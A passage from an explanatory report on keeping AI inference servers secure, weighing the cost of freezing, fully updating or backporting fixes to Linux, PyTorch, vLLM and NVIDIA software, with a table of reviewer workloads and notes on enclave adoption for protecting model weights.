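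That makes about 20 significant updates a year, not counting small releases. Security fixes are harder to count. At least three serious flaws in vLLM, one in PyTorch and two in NVIDIA's open kernel modules became public between April 2025 and early 2026, and the full number is certainly higher.

The simplest policy is to freeze everything, which keeps the review valid without any further reading. But attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was. *Patch-to-PoC* found that AI agents can reproduce many known flaws for a few dollars each. An attacker could therefore cheaply turn a list of fixes into attacks on a frozen server.

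The opposite policy is to adopt every release and read the code it adds. The table below counts only Linux and PyTorch for this policy, so vLLM and the driver would add to the total.

Most developers would want something in between, keeping an old version and adding only the security fixes. Suppose each fix is 30 lines long and a reviewer also reads 1,000 lines of surrounding code.

| Policy | Lines to read in a year | Reviewer-years, with two readers |
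|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt every Linux and PyTorch release | 2.6 million | 17 |
| Freeze, then add 100 security fixes | 103,000 | 0.7 |
| Freeze, then add fixes for all 948 flaws from OpenAI's Linux search | 976,000 | 6.5 |
| Reread a 50,000-line engine four times | 200,000 | 1.3 |

The fourth row shows how AI has changed this choice. Taking only the fixes used to require little work because researchers found flaws slowly. Now one AI search can produce more fixes than a small group can read in a year. The approvers can skip fixes for code that their guest doesn't include, and can postpone fixes for flaws that an attacker could use only after breaking into the server. They can't postpone fixes to the code that reads users' messages or handles the host's virtual devices.

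Someone also has to adapt each fix to the old version, which gets harder as the versions diverge. This isn't possible for NVIDIA's software, because the closed parts come only as a complete release.

Waiting a few months before adopting a new version gives other users time to find its problems. A three-month delay would have avoided the XZ backdoor, which was found after five weeks, and the vLLM memory-corruption flaw, which was in released versions for two months. It would not have avoided the video flaw, which lasted nine months.

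A developer who freezes the software still has to accept new software when buying new GPUs. The vLLM build that Yin and Wang used on an older Blackwell card would not run on the B300. A developer who froze stock SGLang in early 2026 would also have kept its 35% loss.

A 50,000-line engine mostly avoids this dilemma, because two people can reread all of it several times a year. Linux, the driver and the firmware underneath it don't get smaller, so the approvers still have to choose a policy for each.

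### Who has judged the price worth paying

Apple, Google and Meta use enclaves to protect users' data despite the drawbacks, and Tinfoil and Phala have built businesses on enclaves. According to VentureBeat, a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC found that 18% of organizations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The survey covers all kinds of confidential computing, so it doesn't show how many of these organizations protect model weights or use a reduced stack.

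To protect weights, RAND recommends its sealed data center for only a few uses, such as national security. Customers with those needs can accept old models and slow updates in exchange for a much lower risk of theft. A company that competes on new features and price would find that trade much harder to accept.

NVIDIA now markets a version of its technology called Confidential Bare Metal to "frontier model builders", but that doesn't show that any of them has accepted the tradeoffs of a smaller stack. Anthropic's small loader was still early research when the company described it.
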